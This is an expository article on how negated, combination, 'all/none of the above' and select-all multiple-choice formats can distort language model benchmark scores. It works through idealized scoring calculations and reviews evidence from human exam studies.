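# Negated and Combined-Answer Multiple-Choice Questions as a Confound in Language Model Evaluation

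## What are negated and combination questions, and when does their format distort a score?

A negated multiple-choice question asks for the exception, for instance which of four statements is not true. A combination question lists several statements and asks which set of them is correct, with options such as "I and II only". Teachers and examining boards have long used both forms, which also appear in benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to test and compare language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such benchmarks. Of these, 40% included multiple-choice questions and 38% drew on human exams or other existing material, so exam writers' habits can carry over into benchmarks.

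Either form can change a score while the test taker's knowledge stays the same. A student who knows that Saturn has rings may overlook the word "not" and lose the mark. A language model may do the same, and then its score is a less reliable measure of its knowledge than it seems.

### The parts of a question

The stem of a multiple-choice question poses the problem, and the options follow it. The key is the option the scorer counts as correct, and the other options are distractors.

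The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops exams for doctors in the United States, sorts multiple-choice questions into two families. In the one-best-answer family, a distractor can be partly correct. For example, a patient's symptoms may fit five diagnoses to different degrees, and the test taker picks the likeliest. In the true-false family, the test taker has to find every true option, so each one must be plainly true or plainly false. Otherwise test takers have to guess how true a statement must be for its author to count it as true. Combination questions belong to the true-false family, although they look like ordinary questions with one letter to choose.

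### One set of facts in seven formats

The questions in the table use four statements about the solar system: Mars has two moons (true), Jupiter is the largest planet (true), Saturn has rings (true), and Venus is larger than Earth (false). Manuals for exam writers advise against most of the formats shown.

| Format | Stem | Options | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Which statement is true? | A. Mars has five moons. B. Jupiter is the largest planet. C. Saturn has no rings. D. Venus is larger than Earth. | B |
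| Negated | Which statement is NOT true? | A. Mars has two moons. B. Jupiter is the largest planet. C. Saturn has rings. D. Venus is larger than Earth. | D |
| Combination | Which statements are true? I. Mars has two moons. II. Jupiter is the largest planet. III. Saturn has rings. IV. Venus is larger than Earth. | A. I and II only. B. II and IV only. C. I, II and III only. D. I, II, III and IV. | C |
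| Select-all | Which statements are true? Select all that apply. | A. Mars has two moons. B. Jupiter is the largest planet. C. Saturn has rings. D. Venus is larger than Earth. | A, B and C |
| Separate true-false | Mark each statement true or false. | The same four statements, one at a time. | True, true, true, false |
| All of the above | Which statement is true? | A. Mars has two moons. B. Jupiter is the largest planet. C. Saturn has rings. D. All of the above. | D |
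| None of the above | Which statement is true? | A. Mars has five moons. B. Saturn has no rings. C. Venus is larger than Earth. D. None of the above. | D |

The plain question needs exactly one true option, so its statements about Mars and Saturn are false. It still draws on the same four facts as the negated question, so the two are nearly a matched pair, meaning two versions of a question that test the same knowledge and differ only in format. An experienced writer would prefer a more focused question, such as "Which planet is the largest?", because NBME's rule of thumb is that a test taker should be able to answer with the options covered, which is impossible with "Which statement is true?"

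The negated question is logically no harder than the plain one. Anyone who knows that Venus is smaller than Earth can choose D, just as anyone who knows Jupiter's size can choose B in the plain version. But three of the four options are now true, so a reader who misses "NOT" stops at A, the first true statement. Other negated questions use "except" or "least".

The combination question, which test specialists also call Type K or complex multiple choice, can be answered here with only two of the four facts. Knowing that Venus is smaller than Earth rules out B and D, and knowing that Saturn has rings rules out A. Candidates don't need to know about the moons of Mars, and the fact about Jupiter doesn't help because it appears in every option. NBME used such questions for years, with a fixed code: A stood for statements 1, 2 and 3, B for 1 and 3, C for 2 and 4, D for 4 alone, and E for all of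 them. Every option in that code includes either both or neither of statements 1 and 3, so a candidate who is sure of one can infer the other. NBME has since retired the format. It found that clues from the combinations made the questions worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, and that candidates had to keep the code in mind as they worked. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, shows a smaller version with two ordinary options followed by "Both A and B" and "Neither A nor B".

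A select-all question removes those clues because the test taker has to build the set. Scorers usually give credit only for the whole set, so someone who marks Mars and Jupiter but leaves out Saturn scores zero, the same as someone who marks only Venus. With separate true-false statements, the first person would score three out of four and the second would still score zero. Statement-level accuracy is the share of statements a test taker judges correctly when each is presented alone. Of these measures, it comes closest to measuring knowledge directly, though pure guessing scores 50%.

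"All of the above" and "none of the above" make one option depend on all the others. In the all-of-the-above question, a test taker who knows only that Mars has two moons and that Jupiter is the largest planet can infer that D is the correct answer, because it is the only option that allows two statements to be true. When "all of the above" is a distractor, a test taker can rule it out by knowing that one of the statements is false.

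When "none of the above" is the key, the test taker has to reject every other option but doesn't have to come up with a right answer. A person can get the question in the table right without knowing how many moons Mars has, if they know it isn't five. If "Jupiter is the largest planet" replaces the statement about Saturn, the key moves to B and "none of the above" becomes a distractor. NBME sees a further problem when the options are matters of judgment, such as the best drug for a patient. A well-informed candidate may think of a better treatment than any on the list and so choose "none of the above."

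### What the score should reflect

The construct is the concept or characteristic a test is meant to measure, here knowledge of the solar system. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines construct-irrelevant variance as variance in scores that comes from extraneous factors and distorts the scores' meaning. If two students know the same astronomy but one scores lower because she reads stems carelessly, the difference in their scores is construct-irrelevant. *Framework for Use of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Hutson, Schmauder et al., 2026) counts unequal familiarity with a test format among the construct-irrelevant factors. The same plausibly applies to language models, since one model's training data may contain far more exam questions of a given type than another's.

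Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, understanding "except" is part of the skill in a test of contract reading, because an exception can reverse a duty.

Two statistics, difficulty and discrimination, describe how test takers perform on a single question. Difficulty is the share who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination is how well the question separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. Test developers often compute it as the correlation between success on the question and the total score, so it runs from −1 to +1. In one of NBME's worked examples, 90% of the top quarter of test takers and 60% of the bottom quarter choose the key, the option marked as correct. The difficulty is 74% and the discrimination is +0.33, and NBME considers both acceptable. In another example,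 only 2% choose the key and the discrimination is −0.21. The key is almost certainly wrong, and moving it to the most popular option raises the difficulty figure to 76%.

Neither statistic shows why people fail a question. NBME compares two questions that both have a difficulty of 34% and a discrimination of +0.30. In one, 44% of the top quarter choose the same distractor, which may mean it is a second correct answer. In the other, the wrong answers are spread over several distractors, as they are when people guess. A discrimination near zero can indicate that a question measures something different from the rest of the test. But if most of the test consists of combination questions, the total score also reflects skill at combination questions, so a question's correlation with it can still look healthy.

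### When the format becomes a confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the thing being studied, so that we can't tell which of the two produced the result. Suppose a benchmark's law questions are mostly combination questions and its biology questions mostly plain ones, and a model scores 60% on law and 80% on biology. The model may know less law, or it may handle combination questions badly, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), whose *BenchMarker* toolkit flags flaws in benchmark questions, argue similarly that when a model fails a badly written question, nobody can tell whether it lacked the skill or misread the wording. Bean and colleagues add that complicated instructions can hurt weaker models more than strong ones.

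If the cost does differ between models, comparisons are in trouble. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out the algebra for a different case, the effect of compressing a model, and it applies to question formats with little change. Let k be the share of questions whose content a model knows. Let s be the chance that the model gets credit when it knows the content, and g the chance that it gets credit when it doesn't. Then its expected score is

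score = s × k + g × (1 − k)

When two models have the same s and the same g, the gap between their scores is (s − g) times the gap in their knowledge. Suppose one model knows 80% of the content and the other 70%, a confusing format lowers s to 0.9 for both, and g is 0.25, the rate for blind guessing among four options. The models score 77% and 70.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. The better-informed model stays ahead as long as this shared s is larger than g. But if the format confuses the better-informed model more often, lowering s to 0.8 for that model alone, its score drops to 69% and it falls behind the other model.

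Abbas and colleagues state the general rule that measurement error of the same size in every condition can shrink a difference but cannot create or reverse one, while error that varies with the condition can create or reverse one. In human testing, NCME calls the second case differential item functioning when it affects a single question, meaning that groups of equal ability succeed on that question at different rates. The parallel for language models would be two models with equal accuracy on individual statements but different scores on negated questions.

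A uniform penalty still matters when a decision depends on a model's absolute score. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches 75% on a test of dangerous knowledge, a format that lowers every model's score by ten points can keep several models below that threshold.

### How evaluators score a model's answer

A person marks a letter on a sheet. With a language model, evaluators have two main ways to establish which option it picked.

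One way to determine a language model's answer is to use probabilities. For any text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The evaluator supplies the question and the lettered options, ends the text with "Answer:" and takes the most probable of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a benchmarking exercise on Arabic and Islamic culture, used this method. Abbas and colleagues call it lettered scoring and contrast it with cloze scoring, which measures how probable the full text of each option is as a continuation of the question. In cloze scoring, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens. Longer options tend to get lower totals, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), for example, reports scores corrected for length.

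Scoring a model by the probability it gives each option works poorly for some question formats. In cloze scoring, if the prompt leaves out the list of options, the model can't tell which options "none of the above" refers to. A select-all question can have three correct options, but picking the most probable option always yields one.

The other way is to let the model write its answer and then extract the letter. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) prompts the model to output only the letter. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) prompts it to think step by step and close with the phrase "the answer is (X)". A program looks for the last such phrase, and if it finds none, a second model searches the text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) also uses a second model to extract answers, with separate labels for responses that reach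 no clear answer and for those that give several conflicting ones. An extractor built for single letters would need changes to handle a select-all question, where "A, B and C" may be correct.

Custom and access both affect whether a model is scored on its option probabilities or its written answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), probabilities are more common during pretraining, when a model learns to continue text, and written answers are standard after the later training that makes it an assistant. Companies often withhold the probabilities of closed models, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used written answers for those models. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) used both methods on the same benchmarks: option probabilities when the model answered directly, and a final "Answer: X" line when it reasoned first. A score difference between two such settings can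 therefore come from the scoring method as well as from the way the model answered.

Whether the model can write out its reasoning matters more for a combination question than for a plain one, because the model may need to make several judgments before it can choose a letter. When the evaluator reads off letter probabilities or demands a bare letter, the model must judge the statements, combine those judgments and find the matching option in a single forward pass (one run of the text through its layers). Written reasoning spreads this work over many passes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that each new token takes another pass, and the tokens already written carry information forward. A model can write that I, II and III are true and IV is false, and then it only has to look up the letter.

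A single pass can still combine judgments. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), on the design behind most language models, gives the example of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One layer can work out the answer for pairs of digits and the next can merge the pairs into fours, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. In principle, four statements about planets are few enough to combine this way. Whether a particular model has learned to do so has to be measured. A format penalty that appears under letter scoring may shrink or disappear when the same model reasons in writing first.

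## How much can the format change a score when knowledge stays the same?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A hypothetical test taker has a 0.7 chance of knowing whether any given statement is true, independently of the others. She has no false beliefs and is aware of when she doesn't know. She rules out every option that her knowledge excludes and guesses evenly among the rest. Her expected score ranges from 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the format. These figures illustrate how the formats work and are not measurements of people or language models.

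In *Analysis of the reliability of multiple-choice tests with the Monte Carlo method*, Calaf Chica and García Tárrago (2021) simulated students in much the same way. For each option, a random draw decides whether the student knows it, doesn't know it or believes the opposite of the truth, so a question with four options has 81 possible states of knowledge. García-Pérez and Frary (1989) had already modelled knowledge option by option in *Psychometric properties of finite-state scores versus number-correct and formula scores*. They tested a method for estimating, from ordinary exam results, the share of options an examinee could have classified as right or wrong before seeing them together.

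### Plain and negated questions

On separate true-false statements, the test taker knows the answer 70% of the time and guesses correctly on half of the rest, so her expected score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

A plain question with one true statement among four gives her two routes to the key. With probability 0.7 she recognizes the true statement and picks it. If she doesn't, she can still eliminate. She fails to rule out each of the three false statements with probability 0.3, so the number left standing is zero with probability 0.343, one with 0.441, two with 0.189 and three with 0.027. She then guesses among those and the true statement, and her chance of success is

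0.343 × 1 + 0.441 × 1/2 + 0.189 × 1/3 + 0.027 × 1/4 = 0.633

Her expected score on the plain question is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.633 = 0.89.

Negation alone requires no extra knowledge, so her expected score on the negated version, with three true statements and one false one, is also 0.89, provided she recognizes false statements as reliably as true ones. Suppose she misses the word "not" one time in ten. She then looks for a true statement and nearly always finds one, so her chance of choosing the correct answer is only 0.002. Her expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.80. When a test taker does worse on the negated half of a well-matched pair, the likely cause is misreading or, in a language model, faulty processing of the negation.

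She loses the full nine points only if she never notices her mistake. But in 78% of cases she knows at least two of the three true statements, so at least two options look correct to her, which should prompt her to reread the stem. If it always does, her score drops only to 0.87. Misreading lowers scores most when a test taker stops at the first option that fits.

### None of the above and all of the above

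When the first three options are false statements and "none of the above" is the key, she has no true statement to recognize and can only use elimination. Her expected score is then the 0.633 worked out above, 26 points below her expected score on the plain question.

Part of this drop occurs because the question requires more knowledge. On the plain question, she only needs to know the one true statement, but here she can be certain of the key only if she knows that all three statements are false. She knows all three 34% of the time. So if a model loses 20 points when "none of the above" replaces the right answer, an evaluator can't attribute the whole loss to the format.

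"None of the above" also makes a question harder when it is a distractor. With one true statement, two false ones and "none of the above", the test-taker's expected score is 0.82. If she doesn't know that the true statement is true, she can't rule out "none of the above", so even after eliminating both false statements she has to guess between two options. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealized tests, likewise finds these questions harder than regular ones with the same content, and finds that guessing recovers part of the loss when "none of the above" is the correct answer.

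The number of points recovered by guessing depends heavily on how the test taker guesses. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) notes that students with incomplete knowledge may arrive at "none of the above" by eliminating other options. If our test taker chose "none of the above" whenever she recognized no true statement, she would score 1.00 when it is the key and 0.70 when it is a distractor. If she chose it only after ruling out every other option, she would score 0.34 and 0.92, respectively. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that language models pick whichever option seems least wrong, so their scores could be closer to the second pattern.

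"All of the above" has the opposite effect. When it is the correct answer and follows three true statements, knowing any two of them is enough to infer it, and she knows at least two with probability 0.784. If she knows just one (0.189), she guesses between that statement and "all of the above". If she knows none (0.027), she guesses among all four options. Her probability of answering correctly is therefore 0.784 + 0.189 × 1/2 + 0.027 × 1/4 = 0.89. In 44% of cases, she knows only two of the three statements but is still certain of the answer.

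### Clues from overlapping options

This kind of inference plays a larger part in combination questions. For example, a question might present three statements, of which I and II are true and III is false, with the options "I only", "I and II", "II and III" and "I, II and III". Knowing that I is true rules out "II and III", knowing that II is true rules out "I only", and knowing that III is false rules out both "II and III" and "I, II and III".

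| Statements she knows | Probability | Options left | Chance of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, II and III | 0.343 | I and II | 1 |
| II and III | 0.147 | I and II | 1 |
| I and III | 0.147 | I only; I and II | 1/2 |
| I and II | 0.147 | I and II; I, II and III | 1/2 |
| III | 0.063 | I only; I and II | 1/2 |
| I | 0.063 | I only; I and II; I, II and III | 1/3 |
| II | 0.063 | I and II; II and III; I, II and III | 1/3 |
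| None | 0.027 | All four | 1/4 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding the results gives 0.72. The second row shows the clue. She doesn't know whether statement I is true, but the only option that includes II and leaves out III also includes I, so she gets the mark anyway.

On a select-all question about the same three statements, scored all or nothing, she gets no such clues, and her expected score is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61. The list of combinations raises her expected score by about ten points.

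Young, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring how complex multiple-choice questions could contribute to inequity in introductory physics*, attribute these clues to the limited number of answer options. Three statements have eight possible combinations and four have sixteen, but exams commonly offer five options or fewer. In their example, a hockey player passes the puck to a teammate, and students choose which forces act on it the whole way: (1) gravity, (2) the force of the hit, (3) air resistance. The options are 1 only, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3, and all three. A student who knows that the force of the hit doesn't last can cross out three options. Both remaining options include gravity, so the student only has to decide about air resistance.

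The size of the clue depends on which combinations the writer lists. Haladyna, who says nobody should ever use this format, illustrates it with the options "1 and 2", "1 and 3", "2 and 3" and "1, 2, and 3". Each statement is missing from exactly one option, so anyone who knows that one statement is false can identify the answer. If the options in our example followed this pattern, the test taker's expected score would rise from 0.72 to 0.82, with the same three statements and the same key.

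Students can also discover a mistake when their combination of answers is missing from the options. Young and colleagues describe an earlier physics study in which students marked each statement true or false, and about a third gave a set of answers that was not an option in the matching combination question. On the combination question, those students could have seen that at least one of their judgments was wrong.

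### Correction for guessing

Blind guessing earns 50% on true-false statements but only 12.5% on a three-statement select-all question, which has eight possible answers. It seems natural to adjust for this before comparing formats. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the usual formula to 1924. From the number of right answers it subtracts the number of wrong ones divided by n − 1, where n is the number of options. If the test taker answers every question, this amounts to

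corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the score expected from blind guessing. A blind guesser gets 0 on average and a perfect test taker gets 1.

Evaluators of language models use the same correction. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and runs a public ranking of them, describes in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* how it rescaled benchmark scores so that random guessing earns 0 points. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction because its questions have different numbers of options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) averages corrected scores across three question formats, two with a chance level of one third and one with a chance level of one half.

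For our test taker, the correction leaves large differences between formats:

| Format | Blind guessing | Expected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate true-false | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Plain, or negated and read correctly | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Negated, one reading in ten misses "not" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| "All of the above" is the key | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| "None of the above" is the key | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
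| Combination | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Select-all, three statements | 0.125 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Only the true-false format recovers the 0.70 she actually knows. The correction assumes that a person either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. Critics have attacked this assumption since the 1920s, according to Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow. It holds for a single true-false statement, which she cannot partly know. In the other formats, she often knows only some of the statements. That partial knowledge helps her on a plain question by ruling out distractors, but it earns her nothing on a select-all question unless she guesses the rest correctly.

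Within a single format, the correction is harmless but has little effect. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, simulated five-option exams and found that three scoring rules, two of which penalized wrong answers, passed and failed exactly the same people once the pass mark was adjusted to match. Each rule only stretches or shifts the scale. If two models answer every question on the same four-option test, correcting their scores can't change which one is ahead.

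### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The first questionable assumption is that the test taker judges statements one by one. Suppose the question is "Which planet is the largest?" and the options are Mars, Saturn, Venus and "none of the above". Someone who remembers that the answer is Jupiter can choose "none of the above" using the same fact she would need if Jupiter were listed. If she recalls the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guesses blindly, she scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775 on both versions, and the 26-point gap disappears. So "none of the above" requires extra knowledge mainly after open stems such as "Which statement is true?", where she can't recall an answer before reading the options.

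The assumption that she knows each statement independently also matters, because people who know one fact about a topic tend to know others. At the extreme, she knows either every statement in a question or none of them. Her select-all score would then be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.74, and correction for guessing would return exactly 0.70 in every format, provided she reads the stem correctly. Exam data suggest that real students fall between these extremes. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) rescored answers to 18 questions on which dental students had marked five or six statements true or false. The average was 0.86 with credit for each statement and 0.51 with credit only for a perfect set. If students knew each statement independently, the expected perfect-set score would be 0.47 for five statements and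 0.41 for six. If their knowledge were all-or-nothing, it would be about 0.73. The observed 0.51 is much closer to the scores expected under independence, and some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in student ability or question difficulty.

False beliefs change the scores more. Suppose the test taker still knows 70% of statements, but is unsure about only 20% and wrong without realizing it about the other 10%. When her beliefs fit several options, she guesses among those, and when they fit none, she guesses among all four. Her true-false score falls from 0.85 to 0.80, while her score on the plain question falls from 0.89 to 0.71. She now does worse on the plain question than on true-false, because a false belief about any of the four statements can lead her to the wrong option. Her score falls to 0.59 on the combination question, 0.52 on the "none of the above" question and 0.51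 on the select-all question.

Calaf Chica and García Tárrago found a similar sensitivity when they varied how much their simulated students knew. When the students had no false beliefs, ordinary scoring overstated their knowledge by about 2 points out of 10 on average, and scoring with a penalty for wrong answers still overstated it by 0.75. When the students had varying amounts of false belief, ordinary scoring understated their knowledge by 0.33 points and penalty scoring understated it by 2.21. They conclude that penalties make sense where a false belief is more dangerous than a gap in knowledge, as in certifying doctors, but that ordinary scoring otherwise comes closer to what students know.

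Finally, a test taker may not eliminate options at all. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) distinguishes between asking a language model for the likeliest option directly and removing the least plausible options before choosing among the rest. If a model used only the first method and gained nothing from distractors it could have ruled out, its score on the plain question would be 0.775 instead of 0.89. A prompt can also test which options a model can rule out. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes one that tells the model to list the options it would eliminate, with a point for each correct elimination and zero for the whole question if it eliminates the key.

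## What has research on human test takers found about these formats?

The figures in the previous section describe an idealized test taker. Researchers have compared question formats on real students since the 1920s, but they have given exam writers firmer advice than their evidence supports.

### The advice to exam writers

In 1989 Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published a taxonomy of rules for writing multiple-choice questions, which the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* reproduces. In *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked a revised list of 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and against 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. A web page titled *Haladyna (2002)* reproduces the revised list. Haladyna restated the advice in 2022.

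| Format | 1989 | 2002 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Avoid | Avoid | Never use |
| Negated | Avoid | Avoid; otherwise use cautiously, with the negative word in bold capitals | Avoid |
| "All of the above" | Avoid or use sparingly | Avoid | Avoid |
| "None of the above" | Avoid or use sparingly | Use carefully | Avoid |

Combination questions are the only format that all three lists reject outright. The advice on "none of the above" has gone back and forth. In 2022 Haladyna grouped it with "all of the above" as an option that gives clever students clues. The calculations in the previous section support him on "all of the above", but "none of the above" made questions harder there, both as the key and as a distractor. He also accepts "Both A and B" and "Neither A nor B" as options, even though they serve the same function as the two he tells writers to avoid.

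According to *Advances in Item Design*, an article from 1990, multiple-choice question writing had "little scientific basis" and rested mostly on personal experience and the wisdom of mentors. Rodriguez (2014), in *Distractor functioning in modified items*, adds that researchers have tested only a handful of the guidelines. These include the rules on all four formats in the table, but researchers have studied the rule on the best number of options about three times as often as any other.

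Exam writers often use negated questions despite advice against them. Chiavaroli (2017), in *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, gives several reasons, drawn partly from workshops he ran for university teachers. Negated questions are easier to write, because a plain question with five options needs four false but believable statements, while a negated one needs only one and the other options can be true. Many guides also include a proviso such as "if you must", which writers readily apply to their own questions. Medical teachers argue that doctors need to know what not to do. Chiavaroli replies that an exam can test this directly by asking which treatment is contraindicated, the word doctors use.

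### Negated questions

Chiavaroli compared plain and negated questions in two exams for first-year medical students at the University of Melbourne. Each exam had 100 questions and nearly 300 candidates. Reliability in the table measures how consistently a set of questions ranks test takers, and normally falls between 0 and 1.

| | 2006, plain | 2006, negated | 2007, plain | 2007, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
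| Number of questions | 74 | 26 | 59 | 41 |
| Average share correct | 72.0% | 57.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Average discrimination | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Questions with discrimination below 0.20 | 17.6% | 30.8% | 19% | 29% |
| Reliability | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Negated questions were 15 points harder in 2006 and very slightly easier in 2007. Neither result shows the effect of negation, because the plain and negated questions covered different material. Chiavaroli points out that the difficulty of a negated question depends on its content, how plausible the distractors are and how obviously false the key is. A writer who worries about ambiguity may make the false statement so obvious that every test taker finds it.

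The results of the two exams are more consistent on discrimination. Across both, about 20 of the 67 negated questions had a discrimination value below 0.20, the usual threshold for an acceptable question, compared with about 24 of the 133 plain ones. This suggests that negated questions discriminate less well, but a gap of this size could still be chance.

The negated questions were less reliable partly because there were fewer of them, and a shorter test gives noisier scores. The standard adjustment for length raises their 2007 reliability from 0.73 to about 0.80, slightly above that of the plain questions. Their 2006 reliability also rises to about 0.80, below the plain questions' 0.85.

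A further calculation from Chiavaroli's figures shows whether the negated questions ranked students differently. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.71 in 2006 and 0.76 in 2007. Noisy scores can't correlate perfectly even when they measure the same thing, so test specialists divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For 2007 this gives

0.76 / √(0.78 × 0.73) ≈ 1.0

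and the result for 2006 is also about 1.0. Apart from random error, then, the plain and negated questions put the students in the same order. If some students had a lasting weakness with negation that was unrelated to their medical knowledge, the figure should be lower. Any misreading in these exams probably took the form of occasional slips that could happen to anyone.

Chiavaroli thinks such slips should be looked for in single questions, not in averages. One question asked which of five statements about muscle injury was "NOT CORRECT". In both 2006 and 2010, 77% of students answered it correctly, so it was fairly easy. Yet its discrimination was only 0.07 and 0.06, which means that strong students did hardly better on it than weak ones. In 2010, it was the only one of the 100 questions that the top scorer among the 84 students got wrong. The exam's review panel confirmed the answer key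 and could find no explanation in the question's content. Chiavaroli infers that several strong students, including the top scorer, overlooked the "not".

The story is weak evidence, because if a quarter of an exam's questions are negated, a student's single error will fall on one of them a quarter of the time by chance. The wrong answers to this question also don't fit the simplest kind of misreading, in which a student misses the "not" and picks the first true statement. That statement was option A, which only 2% of students chose in 2006 and nobody chose in 2010. The other wrong answers were among the three later options, as they would be if students forgot the negation partway through the list or didn't know the answer.

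A question on a licensing exam for optometrists asked which eye condition was "LEAST" likely to benefit from tinted lenses. Of the 72 candidates, 69% chose the correct answer, hemianopia, but as a group they did worse on the whole exam than the others, so the question had a discrimination of −0.27. Another 17%, about 12 people, chose retinitis pigmentosa, and they tended to be strong candidates. Tinted lenses are especially suitable for that condition, so these candidates had picked the best answer to the opposite question, despite the capital letters in "LEAST". Chiavaroli attributes the error to their training, which led them to match the treatment to the patient who needs it.

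Another of Chiavaroli's examples is less convincing. He lists a question about heart muscle as an anomaly of negation because 46.0% of students chose the key and 45.3% chose option A, with strong students leaning towards A. But option A states that calcium binds to tropomyosin during contraction, when it actually binds to troponin, a neighboring protein. Students therefore had a good reason to mark A as incorrect, and the question arguably has two right answers.

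Chiavaroli acknowledges that his examples don't prove misreading is always the cause. He also notes that when a strong candidate overlooks "not", the error stands out in the statistics, but when a weak candidate does, it looks like ignorance. Item statistics can therefore show that misreading happens, but not how often.

Matched pairs of negated and plain questions would provide better evidence, but they are hard to write. To turn a negated question with three true statements and one false one into a plain question, the writer has to replace at least two of the statements. Harasym and colleagues, whose 1992 article Chiavaroli summarizes, reported several studies in which negated questions were harder than plain versions, but they doubted the results because the plain versions used different wording. A writer could keep all four statements by asking students to mark every true one, but this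 would make it a select-all question, which penalizes partial knowledge much more heavily.

Tamir's 1993 study, also in Chiavaroli's summary, suggests a reason why results vary. Negated questions were harder than their plain versions when they called for complex reasoning, but the wording made no difference when they called for simple recall. Tamir attributed the gap to the extra steps that negation adds, and he estimated that an idea in negative form takes up twice as much working memory as one in positive form. On this account, students are most likely to lose track of the "not" when they are already working through a hard clinical problem, and an exam of only recall questions would show no effect.

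The largest set of questions in this literature also shows no effect. *The Effective Use of Negative Stems and "All of the Above"* analyzes 545 multiple-choice questions from science courses that the author taught at a liberal arts college. The negated questions did not differ from the rest in difficulty or discrimination. One experienced teacher wrote or chose all the questions, and they were not matched pairs, so the result has the same weakness as the Melbourne averages. But it counts against the idea that the word "not" reliably makes a question worse. The evidence from human test takers supports the smaller claim that negation sometimes leads people who know the answer to choose the wrong option, more often on demanding questions, and that the effect on an exam's average can be too small to see.

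### Combination questions

The case against combination questions is stronger. *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) cites Albanese's 1993 review of research on them among the studies that found the format generally harmful to the statistical quality of tests. Several other studies, in fields from mathematics to medicine, found combination questions harder than plain ones.

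The most detailed recent figures come from physics. *Complex multiple-choice questions are inequitable for low-income and domestic students* (Young, Mills and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a University of Michigan practice website that gives students random questions from past exams. It is an earlier version of the paper with the hockey-puck question. The researchers kept only each student's first attempt at a question, which left 75,544 answers from 1,685 students to 951 questions. Only 44 of these were combination questions. Students answered 42.0% of them correctly, compared with 49.9% of the others.

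Part of that eight-point gap comes from differences in content. All 44 combination questions tested concepts, while most of the others required a calculation. The gap shrank to 5.6 points when the combination questions were compared with a sample of other conceptual questions. No question appeared in both formats, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the remaining gap.

The Michigan data give little support to the claim, made by supporters of the format, that combination questions help to pick out the best students. Students who went on to earn an A in the course gave 61.8% of the correct answers to combination questions and 60.2% of the correct answers to other questions, a difference well within the margin of error. Students with higher scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, did better on the other questions but barely better on combination questions.

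Every group that Young and colleagues compared did worse on combination questions. The gap was about 11 points for women, about 11 points for Black, Hispanic, Multiracial and Native American students taken together, and about 4 points for international students. The claim about low-income students in the paper's title is doubtful. Their gap differed from that of other students by only 0.9 points. In the regression that controls for grades, test scores and the other group differences, the odds ratio for low-income students on combination questions is 1.22, and a ratio above 1 means a smaller penalty. The title of the 2025 version omits the claim.

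The small gap for international students counts somewhat against the view that the format mainly burdens people working in a second language, although the study did not record students' home languages. Lack of practice does not explain the penalty well either. Young and colleagues suggest that some students may have been unfamiliar with the format, but in their regression, students who had seen more combination questions did slightly better on ordinary questions and no better on combination ones. The odds ratio was 1.05 for questions in general, and multiplying it by 0.96, the additional effect for combination questions, gives about 1.01.

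The researchers also looked for signs that overlapping options help weaker students by giving away parts of the answer. If they did, weaker students should lose less on combination questions than strong ones. Instead, students who averaged an A in their other courses and those who didn't both lost about eight points. This doesn't rule out that clues help weaker students, because having to judge several statements may also hurt them more, which could offset the benefit.

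Studies that rewrote combination questions as separate true-false statements reached opposite results. In anatomy, rewriting raised students' scores, but in the physics study mentioned in the previous section, students did better on the combination version. Both results can be right if the studies scored the statements differently. The idealized test taker's expected score on a combination question is lower than on true-false statements marked individually, but higher than on the same statements marked only as a complete set, so a study's result will tend to depend on which scoring it uses.

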